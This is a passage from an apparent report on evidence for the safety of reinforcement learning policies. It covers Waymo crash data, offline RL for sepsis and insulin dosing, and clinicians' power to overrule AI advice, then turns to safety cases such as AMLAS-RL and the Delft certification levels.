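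In Waymo's latest data, rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%, compared with 96% for injury crashes at intersections. Careful driving is better at preventing a car from hitting others than at preventing it from being hit from behind.

### Deaths and the contribution of RL

Waymo does not yet report deaths separately because it has driven too few miles for a statistically reliable comparison. At the national rate, its 271.3 million miles would involve about 2.8 deaths, so even a record of no deaths would fall just short of what the rule of three requires. The company has instead reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on the simulator and cover only crashes that human drivers caused. A learned policy might also cause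 kinds of crashes that people rarely cause.

The crash record reflects the whole service, including the maps, the sensors, the remote staff who advise the cars, and the choice of where to operate, as well as the driving software. Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. A different company could not cite the record as evidence for its own driving policy, and Waymo would need further evidence for a city with icy roads.

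Waymo's record also cannot show what RL contributed, even if Waymo used it. Measuring that contribution would require two fleets with the same cars, roads and safeguards, one with RL in its training and one without. Suppose that RL reduced injury crashes by 20% from the present rate of 0.67 per million miles. Each fleet would have to drive more than 500 million miles for the comparison to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is nearly twice as far as Waymo had driven without a human driver by June 2026. A developer could run the comparison much faster in simulation, but would have to show that the simulator was accurate enough to detect a difference of that size.

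## Patient records and clinical trials

A developer can let a driving policy crash thousands of times in simulation. Most illnesses have no simulator that predicts a patient's response to treatment accurately enough for this, and trying doses on real patients to see what happens would be unethical. Blood glucose control is a partial exception, but the policies that Kwon and colleagues trained on one simulated patient did worse on others.

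Researchers usually train treatment policies on hospital records, which show what clinicians measured, which treatments they gave and what happened next. This is called offline RL. Training doesn't involve trying treatments on patients, so there is little evidence about those that clinicians rarely chose.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records of decisions made by someone else. The most common method is importance sampling, which also appears in tests for rare crashes. Let $\pi_0$ be the clinicians' policy and $\pi_1$ the new one. A patient $i$ with $T$ recorded decisions receives the weight

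$$w_i = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_1(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

and the estimated value of the new policy over $n$ patients is

$$\hat{V} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, G_i$$

where $G_i$ is the patient's discounted return. Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's advice count for more. If the policy always recommends a single action, one departure from it reduces a patient's weight to zero.

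Suppose clinicians choose the policy's action half the time and each patient needs 20 decisions. The probability that a patient's treatment matches the policy throughout is $0.5^{20}$, or about one in a million, and a patient who matches has a weight of about a million. A database of 17,000 patients has less than a 2% chance of containing one. If it does, and the return is 100 for survival and −100 for death, the policy's estimated value is about 6,000 if that patient survived and about −6,000 if the patient died.

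Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100, but in the example it still depends entirely on whether one patient lived. Researchers can reveal this problem by reporting the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If one of 1,000 patients has a weight of 1,000 and the others each have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about four.

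Other methods predict outcomes with a model of how patients respond, or combine such a model with importance weights. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends reporting several estimates, along with the effective sample size and a comparison with simple clinical rules. Agreement between the estimates provides only limited reassurance, because they all rely on the same records.

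### Hidden confounding

Clinicians choose treatments partly based on information that the record leaves out. Suppose a drug has no effect. Half the patients are severely ill, and 50% of them die. The other half are mildly ill, and 10% of them die. Doctors can tell the two groups apart at the bedside, but the database does not include what they noticed. The doctors give the drug to 80% of the severely ill patients and 20% of the mildly ill ones.

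In the records, 42% of treated patients die, compared with 18% of untreated patients. A policy trained on these records would learn never to give the drug, and off-policy evaluation would estimate that it cuts mortality from 30% to 18%, when the true effect is zero. Adding more patients would make the estimate more precise without correcting the error.

Some offline RL algorithms stay close to recorded practice so that they rely less on guesses about rare treatments. As Zhao points out, this doesn't correct for confounding.

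### The choice of reward

Survival matters most to patients, but it gives the algorithm only one signal, at the end of a stay that involves many decisions. Measures available sooner can be misleading. For example, a policy rewarded for short stays may send patients home too early. Zhao also advises against using large penalties as the only way to rule out dangerous treatments, because other rewards can outweigh a penalty during training, as with the car at the junction.

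*Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare* found that policies for stabilising sepsis patients could change significantly with the reward function, the length of the time step, the input measurements or even the random seed. If two reasonable rewards lead to different doses for the same patient, a certifier needs a clinical reason to prefer one of them.

### The AI Clinician

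Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by the body's response to infection. Doctors give intravenous fluids and, if blood pressure stays too low, drugs called vasopressors to raise it. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020), septic shock, the most severe form, kills more than 40% of hospital patients who have it, and experts still disagree about the right balance between fluids and vasopressors.

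Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained an RL policy to choose that balance. They used records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital, keeping a fifth of them for validation:

1. They divided each stay into four-hour steps, covering up to 72 hours, and described the patient at each step by 48 variables.
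2. Software grouped similar descriptions into 750 states.
3. They sorted doses of fluids and vasopressors into five levels each, which gave 25 possible actions.
4. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, and excluded transitions seen fewer than five times.
5. An algorithm then found the policy with the highest expected return, where survival for 90 days earned 100 and death earned −100.

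The team repeated this to build 500 models and selected the one with the best lower confidence bound on the validation patients. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated the policy's value at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the clinicians. The policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the clinicians gave. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to those the policy recommended.

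The estimated benefit is implausibly large. With a discount factor of 0.99 and about 14 steps per stay, the average in the training data, survival is worth about 87 points at the start of a stay. The clinicians' score of 56.9 therefore corresponds to a mortality of about 17%, close to the 16.4% of test patients who died in hospital. The policy's 84.5 corresponds to a mortality of less than 2%. The difference is much more likely to come from weighting that favoured patients who would have survived anyway than from better doses of two treatments, which would have to prevent nearly nine deaths in ten.

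The link between matching doses and survival has a similar weakness, because the severity of a patient's illness can affect both. A patient who is barely ill needs no vasopressor and receives none, which matches a policy that recommends none, while a very sick patient receives large, changing doses that can more easily differ from the policy's recommendations.

### The dispute over its evaluation

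Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the main critique, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They showed that a policy of never giving either treatment usually scored higher than the clinicians under the same evaluation method. They also questioned the four-hour time steps, the quality of the test data and the decision to reward only long-term survival, not blood pressure.

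Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, replied that the no-treatment policy scores well because the evaluation method discards patients who received any drug, leaving only the healthiest. They argued that this bias does not explain their policy's score, because their policy recommends more vasopressor than clinicians gave. This is a reasonable defence of the policy, but a high score is still weak evidence that a policy is safe if the evaluation can rank withholding all treatment above the care that doctors gave.

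The reply also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of clinicians had chosen the recommended action. In the other 237, at most 5% had. A simulation built from the records predicted a mortality of 22.47% under the clinicians' own policy, and the actual figure was 22.5%. This shows that the simulation can reproduce mortality under past care, but nobody has checked its predictions where the recommended policy departs from that care.

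Komorowski and colleagues defended the reward more convincingly, citing trials in which treatments improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels but worsened survival. They agreed that four hours is a coarse step, and described the system as "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Several of them had also helped write Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues' *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), which was meant to help researchers use patient records safely.

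### The York redesign

In 2021, Yan Jia and colleagues at the University of York studied sepsis treatment by starting with a hazard instead of a score. They mapped how clinicians would use a policy's advice and asked what could go wrong at each point. One major hazard was a sudden, large change in vasopressor dose, which can make blood pressure dangerously high or low. A reward based only on survival does not directly penalize such changes.

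The York team turned this hazard into a safety requirement and changed the training to discourage large jumps between successive doses. When tested on patient records, the redesigned policy recommended fewer large jumps. A developer can count these jumps directly from the recommendations, without estimating how patients would have fared, so this result avoids most of the problems of off-policy evaluation. However, it covers only one hazard and does not show that patients would live longer.

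### When to start vasopressin

Most patients with septic shock first receive the vasopressor norepinephrine, and doctors may then add a second, vasopressin. In a later, narrower study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used RL to learn when to add it. They trained the policy on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals and 10,217 from 227 hospitals elsewhere. The only decision, made once an hour, was whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with blood pressure, organ function, blood lactate and norepinephrine dose.

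The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the patients from the other hospitals, whereas clinicians gave it to 31%. It would also have started the drug at a lower dose of norepinephrine than clinicians did. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, treatment that agreed with the policy was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

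Kalimouttou and colleagues tested this result more thoroughly than the AI Clinician team had tested theirs. They checked for an association that should not exist, such as one between following the policy and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, and found none that was statistically significant. They also calculated that, to explain the whole result, a hidden confounder would have to raise both the chance of treatment that agreed with the policy and the risk of death by about 46%. That is not very strong compared with the earlier example of a useless drug, in which severe illness made treatment four times as likely and death five times as likely. The records also left out the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control.

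The result also depended on design choices. The association with mortality was no longer statistically significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for the parts of the reward. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and the confidence interval included 1.

The benefit is also larger than earlier trials suggest. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, cites pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs in which the relative risk of death was 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). It recommends caution but notes that timing may explain part of the difference. Natalie Achamallah, an intensive care doctor, says in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that the study does not show that RL makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

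A randomised trial is now testing when to start vasopressin. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* trial describes 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho that alternate between two strategies. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and under the other they wait until it reaches 0.4. The main outcome is death within 28 days. If the lower threshold saves lives, that result will support the policy's general advice to start early, but the trial does not test the policy itself. A fixed threshold might work as well as the policy and would be much easier to certify.

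Several of the same researchers have since extended the work to dosing both drugs. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing with End-to-end Recurrent Q-learning for Dual Vasopressor Control* (2025), Zou, Feng and colleagues note that clinicians are often sceptical of RL because it recommends doses that are impractical to give.

### Trials of insulin dosing

Insulin dosing has better prospective evidence, partly because blood glucose responds within hours and is easy to measure. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, used records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai. They trained a model to predict each patient's glucose, then used it as a simulator to train a dosing policy. A second training objective kept the policy's doses close to those clinicians had given. The model's glucose predictions were wrong by about 2.1 mmol/L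 on average, a sizeable error for a target range of 3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L.

The policy was tested in stages. For 40 past patients, its doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors and 0.95 for senior doctors. This comparison doesn't measure whether patients would benefit from the policy's doses.

Sixteen patients then took part in a trial lasting up to five days. The physician in charge confirmed the doses twice a day and could reject any recommendation. Physicians accepted 90.2% of the recommendations. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and the share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

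The trial shows that doctors can use the policy on a ward, but it had no control group. The patients were in hospital to bring their glucose under control, and they ate standard meals, so many would probably have improved anyway. Even if severe low blood sugar affected 17% of patients, there would be a 5% chance of no cases among 16.

In *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control*, a randomised trial in Shanghai, Ying, Fan and colleagues (2025) assigned 75 patients to insulin doses recommended by software and a control group of 74 to doses chosen by senior physicians. The control group allows a direct comparison between the software and the physicians. The software is a different system, and they do not describe it as RL, so the trial offers a way to test RL policies but is not evidence about them.

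Over five days, glucose was in range 76.4% of the time with the software and 73.6% with the physicians alone. The estimated difference was 2.7 percentage points in the software's favour, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The researchers had decided in advance to count the software as no worse than the physicians if the interval ruled out a deficit of more than 6 points. It did, but the trial did not show that the software was better. Here too, physicians reviewed every recommendation, and they adopted 752 of 760.

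Other dosing policies are at an earlier stage. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin policy trained on 5,228 patients. Its estimated advantage over clinicians was 1.29 points of reward in the first test but 0.39 on patients from outside the original data, which suggests that some of the benefit may not carry over to a new hospital. *Artificial Intelligence in Nephrology* describes uses of RL to adjust sedatives, dialysis patients' target weight and anaemia drugs. Zhao finds that most published work in acute care still consists of policies developed and evaluated on past records.

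### Records, shadow operation and randomised trials

After testing a policy on patient records and before starting a trial, a hospital can run it in shadow operation. The software makes recommendations from live data, but clinicians do not see them. This can reveal practical faults that testing on records misses. For example, the AI Clinician used some laboratory results from the time the blood sample was taken, before a doctor would have received them. In shadow operation, those results would not yet have been available to the policy.

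| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Past records | Where the policy departs from practice, and whether a benefit is plausible | Effects of unrecorded differences between patients |
| Shadow operation | Whether the software works on live data, and how often it gives extreme advice | Whether following the advice helps anyone |
| Trial without a control group | Whether clinicians can use it, and whether it causes frequent harm | Whether patients do better than under usual care |
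| Randomised trial | The average effect of clinicians using the policy, compared with usual care | Rare harms, other hospitals and later versions |

Randomisation deals with hidden confounding because chance, not a doctor's judgement, decides who receives the advice. For low-risk decisions, researchers can also run a micro-randomised trial, in which software repeatedly randomises whether each person receives, for example, an exercise reminder. This also gives them the exact probabilities for the importance weights. Few doctors would accept random changes to a higher-risk treatment such as a vasopressor dose.

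The drawback of randomised trials is their size. If a sepsis policy lowered mortality from 40% to 36%, a trial that randomised individual patients would need about 4,600 of them for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By the rule of three, showing that a serious harm affects fewer than one patient in 1,000 would take another 3,000 patients without a single case.

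### Clinicians' power to overrule

In the insulin trials, a doctor could reject any dose, but this works as a runtime monitor only if the doctor notices bad advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to AI treatment recommendations, points out that in sepsis, the effect of a treatment on one patient's outcome is largely unknowable. A doctor who accepts a poor recommendation may therefore never find out that it was poor.

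Before the 16-patient trial, doctors using Wang and colleagues' system adopted more of its plans after a few weeks, with the acceptance rate reaching 77.5%. The researchers interpret this increase as growing trust. It could also mean that doctors were checking the plans less carefully, and the acceptance rate alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The best direct evidence comes from Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Their system, which they do not describe as RL, predicts mortality under 12 combinations of fluids and vasopressors and recommends the one with the lowest risk. In an evaluation using weighted importance sampling on the records of 6,928 patients, its advice scored higher overall than the clinicians' decisions. But for patients with abnormal results in several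 organ systems, where doctors would most want help, the advantage disappeared and the estimate slightly favoured the clinicians.

The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians written descriptions of six complex cases. Each physician received one type of advice on every case except one, chosen at random, which they decided without advice. A panel of five experts had rated the possible treatments in advance.

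| Advice | Optimal decisions by physicians | Optimal decisions if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. When it was poor, they often chose a similar treatment, such as a slightly different dose, and that treatment was frequently a good one. Physicians' power to overrule recommendations therefore provides some protection.

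The protection was incomplete, though. Physicians chose the recommended treatment in 26.8% of cases when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8.0% when they did not, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Physicians who saw a list of treatments to avoid sometimes rejected good ones because they were on it. None of the three types of advice produced significantly better decisions than no advice.

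These were written cases, with a median of 106 seconds per decision and no patient at risk. On a ward, doctors have more information and more at stake, but also more interruptions. An applicant who relies on the doctor as a safeguard should therefore measure how often doctors catch bad recommendations, for example by inserting wrong ones into simulated cases and counting how many doctors accept them. If one doctor in four accepts a dangerous dose, review reduces the rate of such doses only fourfold. A fixed maximum dose, enforced by separate software, would stop the largest errors even if the doctor missed them.

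## Safety cases that combine the evidence

A dose limit in separate software addresses only one way that an insulin policy could harm a patient, and so does a count of how often doctors catch bad advice. To argue that the whole device is safe, the developer combines such evidence in a safety case, breaking a claim about the device into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly.

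### The structure of the argument

Authors usually draw the argument as a tree. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which is widely used, rectangles contain claims, parallelograms explain how a claim follows from those below it, rounded boxes give context and circles refer to evidence. A diamond marks a claim that still needs support. One branch for the insulin policy might look like this:

- Top claim: the software is acceptably safe for adults with type 2 diabetes on wards where a doctor confirms every dose.
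- Hazard: an excessive dose causes severe low blood sugar.
- Requirements: no patient receives more than a stated maximum, and doctors reject nearly all smaller doses that are dangerous for the patient in question.
- Evidence: tests of the software that enforces the maximum, and simulated cases in which doctors see deliberately wrong recommendations.

The links between claims need as much scrutiny as the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, argue that each step should be deductive wherever possible, so that the upper claim must be true if the lower ones are. Suppose the developer shows that every hazard on a list is under control and concludes that the device is safe. This follows only if the list is complete, so the developer also needs evidence that it is. If the list omits a glucose reading from the wrong patient, for example, the device could be dangerous even though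 every listed hazard is under control.

Real safety cases can be very long. *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems* (Sivakumar, 2024) mentions one for an air traffic control system that has more than 500 pages and refers to about 400 other documents.

### An outline for systems that keep learning

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined an argument for RL systems that go on learning in service. Their top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. To support it, a developer would argue that the system is always in one of four conditions:

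- operating in a safe configuration
- changing its behaviour in response to rewards, without creating a new hazard
- moving safely to a fail-safe state
- in the fail-safe state, with limited functions

Bragg and Habli left the evidence for all four claims to later work. The developer of a frozen policy could omit the claim about learning. Tests of a runtime monitor could support the two claims about the fail-safe state, if the system has such a state. The developer would still have to show that the policy is safe in normal operation, which is the hardest part.

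They also ask how far developers should restrict learning, since a rule against risky actions may stop a system from discovering the safest one. Letting the system make mistakes in a simulator would help, but they note that the simulator may differ from the real environment.

### A safety case for a model car

Sivakumar wrote a safety case for an RL policy that other researchers had trained and tested. The policy drives a QCar, a small model car made by Quanser, across a four-way junction without traffic lights. Up to three other cars approach at the same time, and the policy has no information about whether each will drive cautiously or aggressively.

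The hazard analysis produced two safety goals, to prevent collisions and to prevent unintended acceleration. Sivakumar treated both as ways of avoiding collisions, and none of the resulting requirements limits acceleration. The rest of the case uses three of the six stages of AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases for machine learning. It leaves out the stages on data, training and verification.

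The evidence came from the developers' own experiments. One requirement is that the car avoids collisions at least 96% of the time. Mingfeng Yuan's dissertation, *Intelligent Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving in Dynamic and Interactive Environments*, reports that in 1,000 simulated runs the policy crossed successfully in 96.2%, got stuck in 3.5% and collided in 0.3%. The threshold is a weak test because it is just below the success rate the developers already had. Another requirement is a success rate at least 2% better than that of an earlier controller, which scored 94–95%. The policy improved on that by between 1.2 and 2.2 percentage points, so it may not have met this requirement, although Sivakumar counts it as met.

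The case also includes a requirement that the car perform as expected in every situation within its operating environment. The main physical evidence is four demonstrations, and the cars crossed safely in all of them. Four runs without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 53%.

### The Delft levels

In 2024, Ribeiro and colleagues at Delft University of Technology took a more prescriptive approach, sorting aviation uses of RL into four levels by how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the policy has. The table gives some of the requirements for policies that use neural networks. Applicants must also meet the requirements of every lower level.

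| Level | Worst foreseeable effect | Evidence about the policy | Training environment | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Minor, and a person can compensate | Successful examples from expected operation | Applicant declares that it is a fair representation | Applicant declares that existing functions still work |
| C | Major, possibly a few injuries | Examples that represent the range of operation | Applicant proves that it is reasonably similar to real operation | Extensive robustness tests |
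| B | Hazardous, possibly deaths | Use only in states and actions already tested | Applicant also tests the main disturbances | New certification |
| A | Catastrophic, possibly many deaths | Same as level B | Real but safe environment, or a high-fidelity simulator covering all disturbances | New certification after any change |

The scheme specifies what an applicant must supply, which a general argument like Bragg and Habli's does not. But its strictest rules may be impossible to follow. An aircraft's speed and position vary continuously, so a policy will almost never encounter a state that exactly matches a tested one. Either the rule excludes neural networks from levels A and B, or the applicant must justify how close a state has to be to a tested one. At level A, the applicant would also have to show that the list of disturbances is complete. The Delft team presents the scheme as a starting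 point to develop with regulators.

### A hypothetical air traffic control trial

The Alan Turing Institute's example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, is hypothetical. In it, the Bluebird agent has passed a simulator test based on the training course for human controllers and starts to advise a controller handling live traffic. No such trial has taken place. Researchers have used the simulator test on agents that follow rules or optimisation methods.

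The claim to support is that the agent's behaviour is explainable enough for controllers, developers and regulators to do their jobs. The example suggests four lines of argument:

- Developers can show how each part of the reward function influences the agent's priorities.
- Simulator trials can measure whether explanations help controllers or add to their workload.
- Monitors can detect traffic unlike the training data and prompt the controller to take over.
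- The trial can have clear rules about who investigates problems and who may stop it.

The top claim in this kind of safety case is about explanations, so even a complete case would not show that the agent keeps aircraft apart. The example describes a related weakness. If the reward function gives too little weight to a rare but critical situation, the agent will be consistently wrong there, and explanations may not reveal the error.

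### The six stages of AMLAS-RL

AMLAS was designed for supervised learning. At each stage, developers fill in a template for one part of the safety argument. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted it for RL in 2025 as AMLAS-RL. Their worked example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must cross an area containing eight unsafe zones and one obstacle. The policy receives 48 distance readings and sets the speed of two wheels.

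1. In the scoping stage, engineers analyse the hazards and write safety requirements. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, which could damage its cargo, and hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions.
2. In the requirements stage, engineers translate these requirements into terms that suit the RL component. No translation is necessary here because the policy has complete control of the vehicle. The engineers note that the limits on collisions and unsafe zones conflict with driving straight to the goal.
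3. In the data stage, AMLAS calls for data sets. AMLAS-RL replaces them with plans for training, internal testing and verification. An independent team writes the verification plan, which the developers can't see.
4. In the learning stage, developers write the reward function, train the policy and test it in 1,000 trials with objects in random positions.
5. In the verification stage, the independent team runs 500 random trials and 250 that start 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. It also uses 5,000 further runs to build a simplified probabilistic model of the vehicle, and checks the requirements on that model.
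6. In the deployment stage, engineers test the policy as part of the whole system and record sequences of faulty behaviour. The example stops before this stage.

| | Reached the goal | Mean steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | At least 60% | At most 20 in every mission | At most 10% |
| 1,000 internal trials | 60.2% | 15.94 | 7.56% |
| 500 random verification trials | 60.8% | 15.51 | 5.4% |
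| 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.48 | 7.6% |
| Probabilistic model | 60.4% | 17.52 | 5.8% |

Imrie and colleagues concluded that the policy generally met its requirements but failed two near the obstacle. They recommended returning to stage 3 to revise the plans. The finding supports the use of independent verification, because the developers' own tests had hidden the problem by averaging over all starting positions.

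The vehicle exists only in the Safety-Gymnasium simulator, and for this example Imrie and colleagues assume that the simulator reproduces it perfectly. They plan to repeat the exercise with a physical robot, which would also require evidence about how the simulation differs from reality.

### Whether the vehicle met its requirements

The random trials support the policy less well than the table suggests. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials has a 95% interval of about 57% to 63%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. To conclude with 95% confidence that it is at least 60%, the developers would have needed about 626 successes instead of 602. (This is a one-sided test. For the whole two-sided interval to lie above 60%, they would have needed about 630.)

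If the true rate were 58%, the policy would still have about a one in ten chance of reaching 600 successes. AMLAS-RL also allows developers to train several policies and select the one with the best test results. If ten policies each had a true rate of 58%, the chance that at least one would appear to pass would be about two in three.

More simulator trials are easy to run, but the margin here is very small. If the true rate were 60.4%, the developers would need about 40,000 trials for even a 50% chance of showing that it exceeds 60%. If it were 65%, they would need about 260. They would do better to improve the policy than to keep testing the current version.

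The result near the obstacle is just as uncertain. The policy succeeded in 57.6% of 250 trials, with an interval of about 51% to 64%, so the trials do not show that it fails the 60% requirement there.

The limit of 20 steps in unsafe zones applies to every mission, but the published results are averages. If 70% of missions spent 22 steps in unsafe zones and the rest spent none, the average would be 15.4 even though most missions broke the limit. The trials near the obstacle do show a violation, because their average was above 20 and so at least one mission must have exceeded the limit. For the random trials, the verification team should have reported how many missions went over the limit.

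The collision requirement has the best support. The 500 random trials included 27 collisions, which gives an interval of about 4% to 8% for the collision rate. Near the obstacle the interval is about 5% to 12%, so the true rate there could exceed the limit.

### Errors in the printed formulas

The probabilistic model uses a variable $m$ for the state of the mission, where $m=2$ means that the vehicle has hit the obstacle and $m=3$ means that it has reached the goal. The paper then gives these two formulas for the requirements on reaching the goal and avoiding collisions:

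$$P[m=2] \ge 0.6 \qquad\qquad P[m=3] \le 0.1$$

By the paper's own definitions, the labels in the formulas are swapped, so the formulas require the vehicle to crash in at least 60% of missions and reach its goal in at most 10%. This is probably a printing error, since a policy with 60.4% successes and 5.8% collisions would fail both formulas as printed. But model-checking software cannot detect such a swap, and if engineers had entered the printed formulas, it would have approved a policy that usually crashed.

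The printed reward function has a similar error. It subtracts a penalty from the reward for approaching the goal, but gives the penalty for a collision as −10. Subtracting −10 adds 10, so the formula would reward the vehicle for hitting the obstacle. The low collision rate suggests that the software uses the correct sign. A reviewer would need to compare the formulas in a safety case with those in the software, and ask someone who understands the hazard to read both.

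### Confirmation bias and independent review

People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, which is a form of confirmation bias. After Britain lost a Nimrod military aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, an official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The review called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025). The safety researcher Nancy Leveson has made confirmation bias a central objection to safety cases. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

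Supporters have replied to these criticisms. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some of them, such as the claim that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. Ladkin (2014), on a system safety mailing list, asked why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf do not suffer from the same bias. His question fairly challenges anyone who blames safety cases in particular, but it does not show that aviation has avoided confirmation bias.

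External reviewers are a good defence, but they usually get involved late and only occasionally, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out. Bloomfield and Rushby want developers to search throughout the project for defeaters, which are reasons why part of the argument might fail, such as evidence that contradicts a claim or is too weak to support it. Developers can also write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe. For the delivery vehicle, a countercase might have started with missions near the obstacle and with the difference between an average across missions and a limit that applies to each one.

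According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a safety case is incomplete until its authors have refuted every defeater or accepted it as a remaining doubt. The search for defeaters can be biased, and *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that it also depends on the reviewers' expertise and can become superficial. *Defeater Cards* (2026) recommends recording the reasons for dismissing a defeater so that others can check them.

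Another approach is to ask developers questions instead of having them defend claims. Questions can expose gaps, but someone still has to judge the answers. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) presents 17 questions about RL systems for small drones, which three RL specialists tried out. Asked whether the system could detect unfamiliar or adversarial situations, one specialist admitted to having no complete answer and assumed that the drone already carried a suitable detector. The published example still shows a tick beside this answer.

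### Confidence in the whole argument

It is tempting to calculate how confident a certifier should be in the top claim. Suppose that the claim depends on ten smaller claims, each 95% likely to be true. If they are independent, the probability that all ten are true is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

If a safety case depends on ten claims that each have a 95% chance of being true, and the claims are not independent, the chance that all ten are true could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. In RL the claims are seldom independent, because an error in the simulator can undermine the training, the tests and the probabilistic model together. The 95% figures would also be mostly guesses.

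*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a NASA study, found little evidence that any proposed method of calculating confidence is trustworthy. Researchers usually support these methods with one plausible example instead of a controlled experiment. *Defeater Cards* adds that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a weak argument look rigorous.

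Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to ask whether a piece of evidence distinguishes a claim from its opposite. Let $p$ be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One measure of the evidence's strength is then

$$\frac{p - q}{p + q}$$

The measure is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for evidence that fits the claim and the alternative equally well, and negative for evidence against the claim. If the claim is that the delivery vehicle's true success rate is 61% and the alternative is that it is 59%, 602 successes in 1,000 are only 1.18 times as likely under the claim, and the measure is about 0.08. The test therefore gave almost no help in deciding whether the policy was just above or just below its requirement. Bloomfield and Rushby usually recommend rough judgements (low, medium or high) over exact figures, and a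 rough judgement would have been enough here.

### Updating the case in service

A safety case depends on predictions about how and where people will use the system, so developers need to check those predictions once the system is in service. If the delivery vehicle's developers claimed a collision rate of 5.4% and the first 100 missions had 12 collisions, the chance of 12 or more collisions would be below 1% if the claim were true. They would have good reason to suspend use of the vehicle and re-examine the case.

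This does not work for very rare accidents. An aircraft that meets the limit of one catastrophic failure per billion hours will probably never have one, and neither will many that exceed the limit. Bragg and Habli therefore recommend leading indicators, which are warning signs that appear before an accident. For an RL policy, these might include more frequent interventions by its monitor or a rise in unfamiliar inputs.

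Software can do some of this work. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) links confidence in parts of a safety case to evidence from operation, for the object detector in an automated parking system. Bragg and Habli ask whether an RL system might one day update its own safety case as it learns, an idea they call highly contentious. An obvious objection is that a fault in the system could also affect its updates to the safety case.

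Retraining requires a larger revision. The hazard analysis and many of the requirements may still be valid, but the test results come from testing the old policy. Sivakumar's method includes a step for identifying which parts of a safety case a change affects, but this step remains untested on the model car because the system had not changed.

### Acceptance by authorities

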